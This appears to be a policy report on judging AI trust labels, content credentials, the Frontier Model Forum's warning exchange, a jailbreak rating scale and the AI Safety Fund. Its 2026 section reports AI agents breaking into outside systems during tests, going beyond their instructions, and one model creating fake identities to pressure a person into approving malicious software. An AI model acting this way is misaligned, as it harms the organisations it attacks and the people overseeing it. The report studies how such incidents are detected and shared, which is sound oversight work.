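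A company first has a call with the auditor to settle the scope, according to *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023). The auditor then checks the service against the criteria, and a committee of auditing experts reviews the report. The company must fix any faults they find before it gets the label. The label lasts three years, with two further audits during that time.

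The Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024) contains 43 criteria under four headings: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The foundation revised the list that year to deal with generative AI. A provider now has to explain where its AI may be unreliable, monitor attacks on the model, and let users ask for a person to review an automated output. Some of the new criteria are lenient. For instance, a provider needs only to make "best efforts" to stop a model from revealing personal data. It must also have a way to assess its AI's accuracy, but the criteria don't set a minimum.

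Some of the older criteria largely repeat legal duties, such as reporting a personal data breach to the authorities within 72 hours. A label that confirms legal compliance can still help buyers who can't check it themselves, but it will have little effect on a company that was already complying.

In January 2025 the foundation handed the label over to SGS, a large Swiss testing and certification company. SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025) describes the company as the label's long-standing auditing partner. SGS now both runs the scheme and sells the audits. A foundation that notices lenient auditing can replace the auditor, but SGS would have to discipline itself, and it could lose customers by making the scheme stricter. It still has a reason to be careful, because a scandal over one small label could damage its reputation and its much larger business in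 other industries.

Some of the label's problems with independence predate the handover. Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Label* names three members of the 2022 certification committee, which was supposed to give a second opinion on audits. Two of them worked for the same consultancy. SGS says a panel of experts now reviews the findings. An evaluator should ask who appoints the panel and whether it has ever overruled an auditor.

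### Counting the Swiss labels

By May 2022 five services had the label, from Swiss Re, Credit Suisse, Swisscom, Credit Exchange and PeopleWeek (Swiss Digital Initiative, 2022). Three of these companies, Swiss Re, Credit Suisse and Swisscom, had also been among the seven organisations that tested the criteria before the launch. Companies that volunteer for a pilot tend to be the first customers, but these three had already practised meeting the criteria and had been able to comment on them.

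Another 14 organisations had committed to getting the label that year (Zahn, 2022, *Swiss Digital Initiative takes the Digital Trust Label to the international level*). The commitments were a poor guide to results. A later Daily Excelsior report, *Swiss foundation offers trust label amid growing digital embrace*, listed five of the same organisations (UNICEF, UBS, Coop, OneLog and Julius Baer) as committed to getting the label in 2023. Cisco did follow through, as *Cisco's Webex Suite is awarded the Digital Trust Label!* (Espinosa, 2023) announced. Later announcements also list Swiss Post and the insurer Wefox as adopters.

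That makes at least eight organisations since the launch, and perhaps a few more, because SGS mentions "others" without naming them. Fewer than eight labels may be in force today. The first five would have expired by May 2025 unless their holders renewed them, and Credit Suisse has since become part of UBS.

The label was still on sale in August 2026. SGS's *Digital Trust Label Certification* advertised an audit against 35 criteria, although the catalogue has had 43 since June 2024. The web page may be out of date. But much of what the foundation added concerns AI, so anyone buying an AI service should check which version of the criteria the auditor used.

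### What labels do to users' trust

Scharowski and colleagues used the Swiss label to study how ordinary people respond to labels on AI. They interviewed 12 people for 60 to 90 minutes each, then surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each survey participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. Participants rated both uses from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and rated them again as if the AI had received it.

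| | Before | With the label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

These are small to medium effects. Even with the label, people trusted AI in high-stakes decisions less than they trusted unlabeled AI in low-stakes ones. The study's design probably exaggerates the changes, because everyone rated the same AI twice, with information about a label in between, and could guess what the researchers were interested in. The study had no comparison group that rated the AI twice without a label.

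De Almeida and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. Their three experiments all used fictional AI systems. The first two, with 128 and 232 participants, concerned a tool called MyJob that screens job applications. The third, with 846 participants from an approximately representative UK sample, added systems for university admissions and for recommending music and television series. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

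Labels increased trust in every experiment, but by very different amounts. A simple label raised trust in MyJob's competence by about 1 point in the first experiment and 2 points in the second, even though the label, the tool and the recruiting method were the same. A more detailed label, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, raised it by 2.6 points in the second experiment but only 0.8 points in the third. The third result deserves the most weight because participants in the first two experiments were recruited through social media and were mostly young and highly educated.

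The Swiss participants responded more strongly to the label when the stakes were high, but de Almeida and colleagues found no significant difference between high and low stakes. Their experiment was larger and randomised, so the simplest reading is that a label raises trust in a hiring tool and a music app by similar amounts. This is worrying because a mistaken label on the hiring tool would do far more damage.

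Labels can also make people think less of products without one. In the third experiment, some participants rated one system with a label and one without, while others rated two without. The first group rated their unlabelled system's competence at 3.9, compared with 4.2 in the second group, and was also less willing to use it. The researchers told participants that the system "has not received a certification label". Companies don't advertise that their products lack a label, so the effect may well be weaker in a shop or an app store.

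### Why more trust can be a bad result

None of these experiments can show that a label helps people choose well. The AI systems were imaginary, so there were no good or bad ones to tell apart. Participants would presumably have trusted a terrible hiring tool just as much if it had carried the same label. De Almeida and colleagues write that users have to rely on perceived trustworthiness because they can't assess the real thing. They describe the challenge as making the two match, and whether a label does that depends on the audit behind it.

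Suppose 100 AI products apply for a label, and 60 are sound and 40 unsound. A strict auditor passes 90% of the sound products and 20% of the unsound ones. A lenient auditor passes 90% of both.

| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Sound products with the label | 54 | 54 |
| Unsound products with the label | 8 | 36 |
| Share of labelled products that are sound | 87% | 60% |
| Share of unlabelled products that are sound | 16% | 60% |

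If the auditor is strict, users are right to trust labelled products more and unlabelled ones less. A labelled product from the lenient auditor is no more likely to be sound than one picked at random, so the extra trust is misplaced, and users would also be wrong to avoid the ten products that failed. But a survey of users' trust could give the same result in both cases, and the lenient scheme would look more successful because it issued 90 labels instead of 62.

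Real schemes are voluntary, so a missing label is harder to interpret. Most products have none because their makers never applied. A small company may have a sound product but no money for an audit, and the experiment suggests it would lose some trust when a larger rival gets a label.

The people in the Swiss interviews saw some of these dangers. Several pointed out that the label didn't cover accuracy, and some thought it could lead to "blind trust" unless it did. They also wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they assess. Only two of the 12 said that "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected from the name, and only 55% of the survey participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns. Users will tend to read their own idea of "trust" or "fair" into a label, so the people running a scheme should test whether users understand the label before measuring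 whether they like it.

### How content credentials work

The Swiss criteria also require a provider to use a technical standard for disclosing who created or changed a piece of digital content, and how. Content credentials can do this. The standard for them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a consortium whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and the BBC. A credential goes through four stages:

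1. A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator writes a record of what it did, for example that an AI model generated the picture.
2. The software calculates a cryptographic hash of the picture and includes it in the record, which ties the record to that exact file.
3. The software signs the record with a secret key. A certificate, issued by a company that vouches for identities online, links the key to the maker of the software or to the publisher.
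4. When somebody edits the picture with compatible software, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the earlier one.

To check a credential, a viewer's software recalculates the hash, verifies the signature, and looks up whether the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. If someone has altered the picture without updating the record, the check fails.

The check confirms who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but it doesn't confirm that the record is true or that the picture isn't misleading. A camera that photographs a fake image on a screen will still produce a valid credential, because the photograph itself is real. A missing credential doesn't mean much either, since most pictures have never had one and anybody can delete one from a file.

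C2PA runs a conformance programme for products that create or check credentials. Makers have to show that their software follows the specification and protects its signing keys, because a thief with a stolen key could sign fakes in the maker's name. The programme assesses the software but does not review the pictures. C2PA lists the products that pass, along with the certificate issuers whose signatures other software should accept. An evaluator should check that the product is on this list, since C2PA membership is separate from conformance.

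### Where the credentials disappear

A credential is metadata stored in the file with the picture, so it is easy to lose. Social media platforms usually compress uploaded pictures and videos, and may discard the metadata in the process. A screenshot creates a new file without the credential, and converting the file with software that doesn't support the standard can also remove it. Developers can add a backup by hiding a watermark in the picture or storing a fingerprint of it in a database, so that software can recover the lost credential. These methods help only if the platform checks for the watermark or fingerprint.

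Platforms can fail at different points, and a single "success rate" would hide the difference. One platform might keep the credential in the file but never show it to users. Another might read the credential on upload, display its own label, and then delete the metadata. Its users would know that the picture came from an AI model, but anyone who downloaded it and shared it elsewhere would pass on an unmarked file.

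An evaluator can measure this with ordinary accounts and a few days' work. They create pictures and videos with several AI tools, confirm that the credentials are valid, and upload the files to each platform. For each post, they record whether a label appears in the normal view on a phone, whether it appears only after a tap, and whether the credential is still in the file after download. The test should also include real photographs, because otherwise a platform that labelled everything as AI would get a perfect score. A third batch, with the credentials deleted before upload, shows whether the platform can detect AI content any other way.

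The sample doesn't have to be huge. If 30 of 100 test posts on a platform carry a visible label, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. But testers learn little about other tools if they make all 100 posts with the same one, so it is better to make ten posts with each of ten tools. Platforms and AI tools also change often, so a result from a year ago may no longer hold. C2PA member companies could run this test on their own platforms every month and publish the rates, which would be more useful to the public than another statement of support for the standard.

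### Six things to check on any label

An evaluator of a product label should find out who audits, who pays the auditor, how many applicants fail, when the label expires, on what grounds it can be withdrawn, and whether there is a public register. The German specification and SGS's page on the Swiss label leave several of these questions unanswered.

| Check | German label | Swiss label |
|---|---|---|
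| Who audits | The maker or a third party | SGS, the "main" audit partner |
| Who pays the auditor | Left open | The applicant, at a fixed price |
| Failure rate | Not stated | Not stated |
| Expiry | No rule | After three years |
| Withdrawal | No rule | Not stated |
| Public register | Not mentioned | Not on SGS's page, though the foundation kept a list |

Applicants normally pay for the audit, since few buyers would. A fixed price is better than a fee that depends on passing. Applicants may still shop around for an easy auditor, or an auditor may go easy on a regular customer. A scheme can reduce these risks by assigning auditors to applicants, or by paying a second firm to repeat a random sample of audits and publishing how often the results differ.

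The failure rate depends on when it is measured. In the Swiss scheme, applicants fix the faults the auditor finds and then pass, so nearly everyone who persists eventually gets the label. That can be good, because the fixes improve the product. It is more useful to know how many applicants had faults at the first audit, what the faults were, and how many applicants gave up. If hardly any have faults at the first audit, either the criteria are too easy or only the best companies apply.

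A company may replace an AI service's underlying model several times in three years, and an audit of the first version is weak evidence about the last. The Swiss scheme's interim checks help, but a major change to the model should trigger a new check. Buyers can use their contracts to require suppliers to report such changes and say whether the auditor has looked at them.

The rules for withdrawing a label should state what leads to withdrawal, who decides and how the public finds out. In the Swiss scheme, the place to look for these rules would be the code of practice that auditors must follow. If a scheme has never withdrawn a label, its products may be excellent, or it may not be checking them. The number of complaints it has investigated helps show which.

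A register makes the other checks possible. It should list the exact service and version, the criteria used, the auditor, and the dates of award and expiry, and keep expired and withdrawn labels visible. The Swiss foundation gave each labelled service a certificate with a tamper-proof QR code. The code prevents forgery, but buyers need a register to find out whether a genuine certificate has expired.

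A label's scope matters as much as these six points. Cisco's label, for instance, covers its Webex Suite, not everything Cisco sells. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* recommends asking what the assessor looked at, against which requirements, who did the work, and what others will recognise the certificate for. Of the three schemes that BSI, the British standards body, launched in October 2026, one tests how well a finished chatbot or similar application answers, and another looks at how a company manages the risks of a particular product. Of these two, only the risk scheme leads to BSI's "Mark of Trust", so a buyer could see the mark on a product whose answers BSI has never tested.

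The third BSI scheme covers biometric systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. For these systems, it can matter legally who performs the conformity assessment, the check that a product meets a written standard. BSI was still seeking official designation when it launched the scheme, so for now its service only helps companies prepare for the formal assessment. A company would be wrong to advertise the result as proof of compliance, however thorough BSI's work was.

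## Judging the exchange of warnings between companies

The warnings that AI developers send each other rarely go beyond a few security teams, because publishing them could help attackers. Outsiders can't look them up as they can a trust label or part of a benchmark, so they have to judge the exchange by its rules, any totals the companies release, and how the companies behaved when something went wrong. This happened in 2026, when AI models from four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members broke into other organisations' computer systems.

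### What the companies agreed to share

All six members signed the Forum's voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum had spent about a year defining its scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model that someone could exploit. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from.
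- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A warning might describe who the attackers are or how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, model evaluations and plans for handling incidents. For instance, a company may use a warning to create training examples that close a known safety gap.

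Such limits make sense because a warning about a dangerous capability also reveals to competitors what the sender's models can do. They are hard to enforce, though. An engineer who reads the warning can't forget it when they return to other work, and the Forum hasn't said what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

### How a warning travels

The Forum has described the exchange only in outline. A company finds something that fits one of the three categories and shares it through a confidential system, and the recipients use it for the permitted purposes. The Forum also tried out briefings on members' publications, including Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on attackers, and helped notify researchers at the other companies.

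The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three updates but not the text of the agreement. The Forum hasn't disclosed:

- who decides whether an item qualifies
- whether every member receives it or the sender chooses
- whether the Forum's own staff can read it
- whether recipients learn who sent it
- how quickly a company should share what it finds
- whether recipients have to report what they did about it.

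In November 2025, Felstead found very few public details about the mechanism. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, called the agreement's implementation and use unclear.

The Frontier Model Forum has since given two accounts of the results. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gave no numbers, dates or examples, so the statement would be true even if only two companies had exchanged one item in each category.

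In the May brief, the Forum went further and credited the exchange with concrete safety and security improvements across member firms. This claim is plausible, and the Forum could support it by describing one flaw that every member has since fixed.

Governments receive nothing directly through the agreement, because only members take part. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with other frontier developers first, and is exploring what it could share with governments. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides the Forum presented at a workshop on 14 May, adds that the Forum has no part in mandatory incident reporting. Meserole told Congress that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government. An agency may therefore hear about a flaw from the company that found it.

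The public gets even less information. The Forum has used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It expected to share more about this work later in 2026, but it considers some of the tools too sensitive to publish.

### Why rivals hold back

A company that shares a warning may expose a flaw that its customers don't know about or reveal how far its research has come, while its rivals get much of the benefit. In the May brief, the Forum names three fears that discourage sharing: penalties from regulators, competitive disadvantage and legal liability. Uncertainty about antitrust and export-control law makes all three worse. Meserole also asked for clarity about when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to a government agency.

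Legal protection can reduce these fears. The Forum recommends that taking part in an exchange should not in itself trigger a duty to report to a regulator. This is reasonable, since companies would share less if every warning started an official process. But a carelessly written rule would let a company tell only its rivals about a serious incident. It would be better to base the duty on the incident. A company whose system broke into a hospital's network would then have to report the break-in whether or not it had warned its competitors, but regulators could not use the warning as evidence against the company.

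Anonymous reports protect companies from embarrassment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats anonymity as one of several design choices, along with how a system handles near misses and whether a regulator runs it. Anonymity would work poorly in a group of six, because each recipient has only five possible senders to consider and technical details will often identify the model. It would still help with a warning about an attacker who targets every company, and it would work better if the Forum admitted more companies.

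A neutral intermediary can remove names, combine reports from several companies about the same attacker, and follow up with recipients that haven't responded. The Forum seems reasonably neutral among its members, since they have equal board seats and apparently pay a flat fee. But because its members control it, it is less neutral between them and the people their systems might harm. An intermediary with some independence could have the power to alert an outside organisation in danger, even if the company that sent the warning would rather wait.

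### What the cybersecurity centres do differently

Other industries, such as banking and energy, have exchanged cyber-threat data for decades through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Meserole describes the Forum's channel as a complement to these centres.

A typical ISAC warning contains fingerprints of malicious software or internet addresses that attackers use. A bank can share these without revealing much about itself, and other banks can load them straight into their defences. An AI developer's warning may instead describe a weakness in its own product, which is more embarrassing to share and may take much longer to fix.

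Most members of an ISAC are themselves potential victims. The Forum's members make the technology, and many potential victims, such as water utilities and smaller software companies, don't belong to it. The six companies could exchange warnings quickly and still leave those organisations uninformed.

Many cybersecurity groups label each item with the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code for how widely recipients may share it. The Forum could use the same code to mark which warnings may go to governments or to the organisations at risk. It has not said that it already does this.

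### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Companies also need to know which warnings are urgent. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. No company can fix that many at once. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposes a common scale so that companies can compare findings and deal with the most dangerous first. The scale covers only jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks.

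Each jailbreak gets a score from 0 to 3 on four dimensions, which Tom's Hardware describes as follows:

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools offer | The model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
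| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The first two dimensions measure severity and the last two likelihood. The Forum adds the results into an overall rating from low to critical, but capability gain can set a minimum and a maximum for that rating. For example, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find.

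Several of these judgments are subjective. If each dimension counted equally, two assessors who differed by one point on all four would be four points apart on a total out of 12. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. The assessors should work separately on jailbreaks they haven't already discussed, and the Forum should publish the results of both tests. Until then, the scale is a draft. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026.

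A jailbreak's rating may also fall over time, because capability gain depends on what attackers can already do with other tools. This is useful for a security team deciding what to fix this week, but it makes the rating a poor measure of whether AI is getting safer, since the rating falls even when a competitor releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. Every rating should therefore include its date and the tools the assessor used for comparison.

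The scale closely resembles a draft by Anthropic and partners in its cybersecurity programme. That draft had four similar dimensions and a moving baseline. Mitchell (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* on 3 July, just after Anthropic had made its Fable 5 model available again. According to AI Frontiers, the US government had shut down access to Fable 5 after an alleged narrow jailbreak. A scale that gives narrow jailbreaks a low score for scope could help a developer argue that a shutdown was excessive. The developer might well be right, but officials should know that companies with an interest in making that argument helped write the scale.

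Anthropic's draft included a useful safeguard that let assessors raise the calculated rating, for example when no quick fix existed, but never lower it. Officials should check whether the Forum's version has the same rule. To judge uptake, they can ask each member whether it now uses the scale. Executives from five of the six endorsed the scale in the Forum's announcement, and the absence of the sixth, Meta, doesn't show that it objects.

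### Five measures that reveal no secrets

The Forum could publish enough about the exchange to let outsiders judge it, without revealing any of the warnings. The Tech Coalition already publishes yearly totals for Lantern, whose material is at least as sensitive. Five measures would be the most useful, although companies could make their results on each look better than they are.

The **number of items shared** in each category would show whether anyone uses the channel, but it depends heavily on what the companies call an item. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, citing Axios, says that most of those incidents aren't known to have caused real-world harm. A company that forwarded thousands of trivial incidents would look far more cooperative than one that sent a single urgent warning. Counting only items above an agreed severity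 would help, though companies could then argue about how severe an item is.

The Forum should publish the longest time members take to share a warning after discovering a problem, as well as the median and mean. If members share nine warnings after two days and a tenth after 84 days, the median is two days and the mean about ten, so neither reveals the 12-week delay. A company that doesn't look for problems can also score well, since the clock starts only when somebody finds one. Measuring the time from the event to its discovery would reveal slow detection.

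The **share of warnings acted on** depends on whether warnings or deliveries are counted. If one company sends 20 warnings to five others and exactly one recipient acts on each, the Forum could claim that members acted on 100% of warnings, although they acted on only 20 of the 100 deliveries. Even 20% could be fine if the other recipients had already fixed the problem. Recipients should therefore be able to answer "acted", "already protected", "not relevant" or "not yet assessed". A large share of "not yet assessed" answers would be the bad sign. The answers are still self-reported, so someone should check a sample.

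**Share of members contributing.** In a consortium of six, one company can supply nearly all the warnings while the others only receive them. Reporting how many members contributed, such as "four of six", would help reveal this without naming anyone. The figure can mislead because a single trivial warning makes a company a contributor, and a company with excellent security may have less to report. Publishing the largest contributor's share of warnings as well would give a fuller picture.

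**Outside audit of the log.** An auditor bound by confidentiality could verify the other four figures. The most important failure is a warning that nobody sent, and the log won't show it. The auditor should therefore also draw a random sample of incidents from each company's internal records and count how many should have been shared through the exchange but weren't. Even this fails if the company didn't record the incident, or if the auditor depends on the Forum for future work.

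### What happened in 2026

The intrusions that AI developers disclosed from July to September are a natural test of these exchanges. Several companies had similar problems within months of each other, and an early warning from one might have helped the others find theirs.

| Company | How it learned of the intrusions | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unclear, but staff missed earlier misbehaviour for weeks | 21 July |
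| Anthropic (three cases) | It reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's announcement | 30 July |
| Meta | A testing partner reportedly told it | 5 August |
| Anthropic (a fourth case) | It found the case in August while preparing records for an outside evaluator | September |
| Google | Not disclosed | 18 September |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had failed for weeks to notice that the company's systems had started misbehaving in cybersecurity tests in the spring. After OpenAI acknowledged its role, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its first three cases on 23 and 24 July, two or three days after OpenAI's announcement.

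This is good evidence that a warning can change what a rival does. Anthropic already had the records and apparently searched them because of what had happened at OpenAI. But the warning was a public announcement.

Meta seems to have learned another way. *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, which Simonnet wrote for a security vendor, says that a testing partner notified Meta. Irregular, a start-up that tests AI models, ran the evaluations involved at Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. Irregular's spokesperson said that Meta's case involved a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A short message telling other developers to check their tests with Irregular could therefore have been very useful, without revealing secrets about anyone's model.

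Google's model hacked three companies in May. Google confirmed this seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. The public record doesn't show when Google found out.

Anthropic's fourth case dated from January, earlier than any of these. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* explains that Anthropic had used an AI agent to search its records, and the agent missed the case. If Anthropic had noticed it in January and told the other companies, they might have checked their own tests before Google's intrusions in May. But nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to share, so no agreement could have produced that warning, and better detection would have helped more than a faster exchange.

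### Did the Forum pass on any warnings?

The public record isn't enough to answer this. It documents a public announcement that prompted Anthropic's search and, according to Simonnet, a notice from a testing partner to Meta. No published account seems to credit a warning sent through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum promised in May to share more lessons from the exchange over the coming months, but on 10 September the newest item under "Latest News" on its publications page was still the February update. The jailbreak scale came later, but it rates ways of getting past a model's safeguards, whereas these agents went beyond their instructions during tests.

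The companies may nevertheless have warned each other promptly in private. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's public statement, which mildly suggests that Anthropic had received no useful warning before then. But OpenAI may have understood the problem only shortly beforehand. Google's late confirmation is also weak evidence about the Forum, because Google could have received a warning in July, found its own cases and kept quiet. Nothing the Forum has published about the agreement requires members to tell the public.

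It isn't clear that the agreement covers such events. A badly configured test environment is not obviously a flaw in a model, and an agent that breaks out is not an outside attacker. But "model autonomy" is among the examples of concerning capabilities, so a company that wanted to share could probably have done so. The Forum also argues in its May brief that voluntary exchanges suit near misses and early warning signs better than formal reporting does. By that reasoning, the agents' earlier misbehaviour was well suited to a voluntary exchange. OpenAI told ITPro that the AI community still had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour and that it was developing a framework of its own.

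Some of the organisations affected would have learned nothing even if the six had exchanged warnings perfectly. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health-statistics portal on 18 June, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said publicly that this was too long. If the 84 days are counted from the intrusion, they don't show how long OpenAI knew about it before telling anyone. Counting warnings between developers would not capture this delay, so the time taken to notify victims needs to be measured separately.

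Anthropic disclosed another incident on October 23, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). That summer, its Mythos 5 model had created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malicious software. This happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, so a government body had a direct connection to the case, independent of the Forum.

An official or journalist could ask OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google when they discovered each intrusion and when they first told another member of the Forum. The answers, which the Forum could check against its log, would settle much of the uncertainty about whether the exchange worked when its members needed it. The intrusions are already public, so disclosing the dates would hardly help attackers.

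## Judging research funding and priority setting

Besides exchanging warnings about known flaws, consortia pay outside scientists to look for new ones. An evaluator can judge the resulting research much like any other, but it is harder to judge whether a consortium funded the right research, because studies that nobody funded can't be examined. The AI Safety Fund is a good example because it has published its calls for proposals, named the winners of its latest round and produced two finished tests.

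### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (now listed as Schmidt Sciences) and Jaan Tallinn. Two of these donors have ties to the companies. Schmidt used to run Google, and both he and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum's annual report lists the donors but not how much each gave.

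The donors had the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit with no AI products, run the fund through its arm Meridian Prime. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), the institute promised a call for proposals within a few months and an advisory board with a range of perspectives. The fund gave its first grants in April 2024 to researchers it had approached itself, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The open calls came later, 13 months after the launch. Approaching researchers directly gets a new fund started quickly, but nobody else can compete, and outsiders can't compare the winners with rejected applicants.

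The later calls were much more open. Meridian Prime's biosecurity *RFP* (2024) offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year and listed eight criteria, including practical impact, a plan for peer feedback and the safe handling of sensitive findings. It also stated that the fund "is independent of its funders" and that criticism of them would not rule out a proposal. Applicants could read a conflict-of-interest policy and a template grant agreement. An evaluator should check the publication terms in such an agreement, because a funder that can delay or edit a paper has more power over the results than one that only picks the topic.

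Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the AI Safety Fund. Applicants had submitted proposals that January, and the Forum made the awards in November, so the selection process spanned the handover. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports a "rigorous review process" and more than 100 proposals, but it doesn't name the reviewers or say who made the final decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the selection Meridian did.

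The handover removed the fund's best protection, because the four corporate donors all have seats on the Forum's board and so now help govern the body that awards their money. If the Forum has delegated the decisions to an outside panel, it should name the panel and state whether the board can overrule it. Until it does, the 2024 claim of independence is not a reliable description of the fund today.

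Direct management saves the cost of an intermediary and brings grantees closer to the engineers who might use their work. But the Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", and a company's idea of a bottleneck may well differ from a public health agency's.

### Totals that don't quite match

The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, for a total of at least $9.2 million across 23 grants. The average grant rose from about $333,000 to about $473,000 between the rounds.

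However, the Forum's executive director wrote in the annual report that it had "allocated more than $10m" through its partnership with the fund. The gap is at least partly a matter of wording and may have an innocent explanation. The $10m may include Meridian's running costs or research that the Forum funds directly, such as a laboratory study described below. The director may also have used the size of the fund as a round figure for the grants.

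The reported size of the fund also varies. The annual report gives $12 million, while the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives "$10 million+", the figure from the launch. Both can be true if donors added money later. If $12 million is the total, at most about $2.8 million, less expenses, was left after the second round. A one-page table of donations, grants and costs would resolve these discrepancies. For now, $9.2 million is the safest figure for money awarded to researchers.

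### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's virology test is the fund's best-known product. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the test, which is meant to measure the practical knowledge that virologists pick up in laboratories rather than from textbooks. The developers recruited 68 experts with an average of almost six years of research experience, who contributed more than 500 questions from their own experiments. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. The developers then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322, of which 221 include an image.

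SecureBio set a human baseline by giving virologists only the questions in their declared areas of expertise. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to their expertise. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%.

Human experts were scored against official answers that each reflect the agreement of several virologists. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus, which helps explain their low score, while AI models were surprisingly good at it. The models may therefore be more like a group of experts working together than one brilliant expert. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* describes a $37,000 grant, awarded in March 2025, to find out how well experts do when they work as a group, which is the fairer comparison. SecureBio also found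 a few questions on which the models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and it isn't obvious which was right.

A high score doesn't show that a novice could make a virus, because the test covers advice and SecureBio left out the most hazardous material. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, are paying for a study that tests novices' abilities more directly. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the results and decides whether and when to release them. This is better than letting the funders decide, if the board explains any long delay.

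Anthropic and OpenAI have reported scores on questions from SecureBio's virology test in the documents they publish with new models. xAI, which isn't a Forum member, names the test in its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Developers can run the test with open-ended or multiple-choice answers, and if a model can't read images, they can use only the 101 text-only questions. Anyone comparing two scores should check that both come from the same questions in the same format.

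It is less clear whether the test has changed what developers do. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta found that its coding model did about as well as the human experts but no better than other open models. Meta judged that the model added no severe risk beyond those already present and released it with open weights. That reasoning is defensible for one model, since an attacker could use another. But if every developer compares its model with its rivals' models, scores could keep rising without ever stopping a release.

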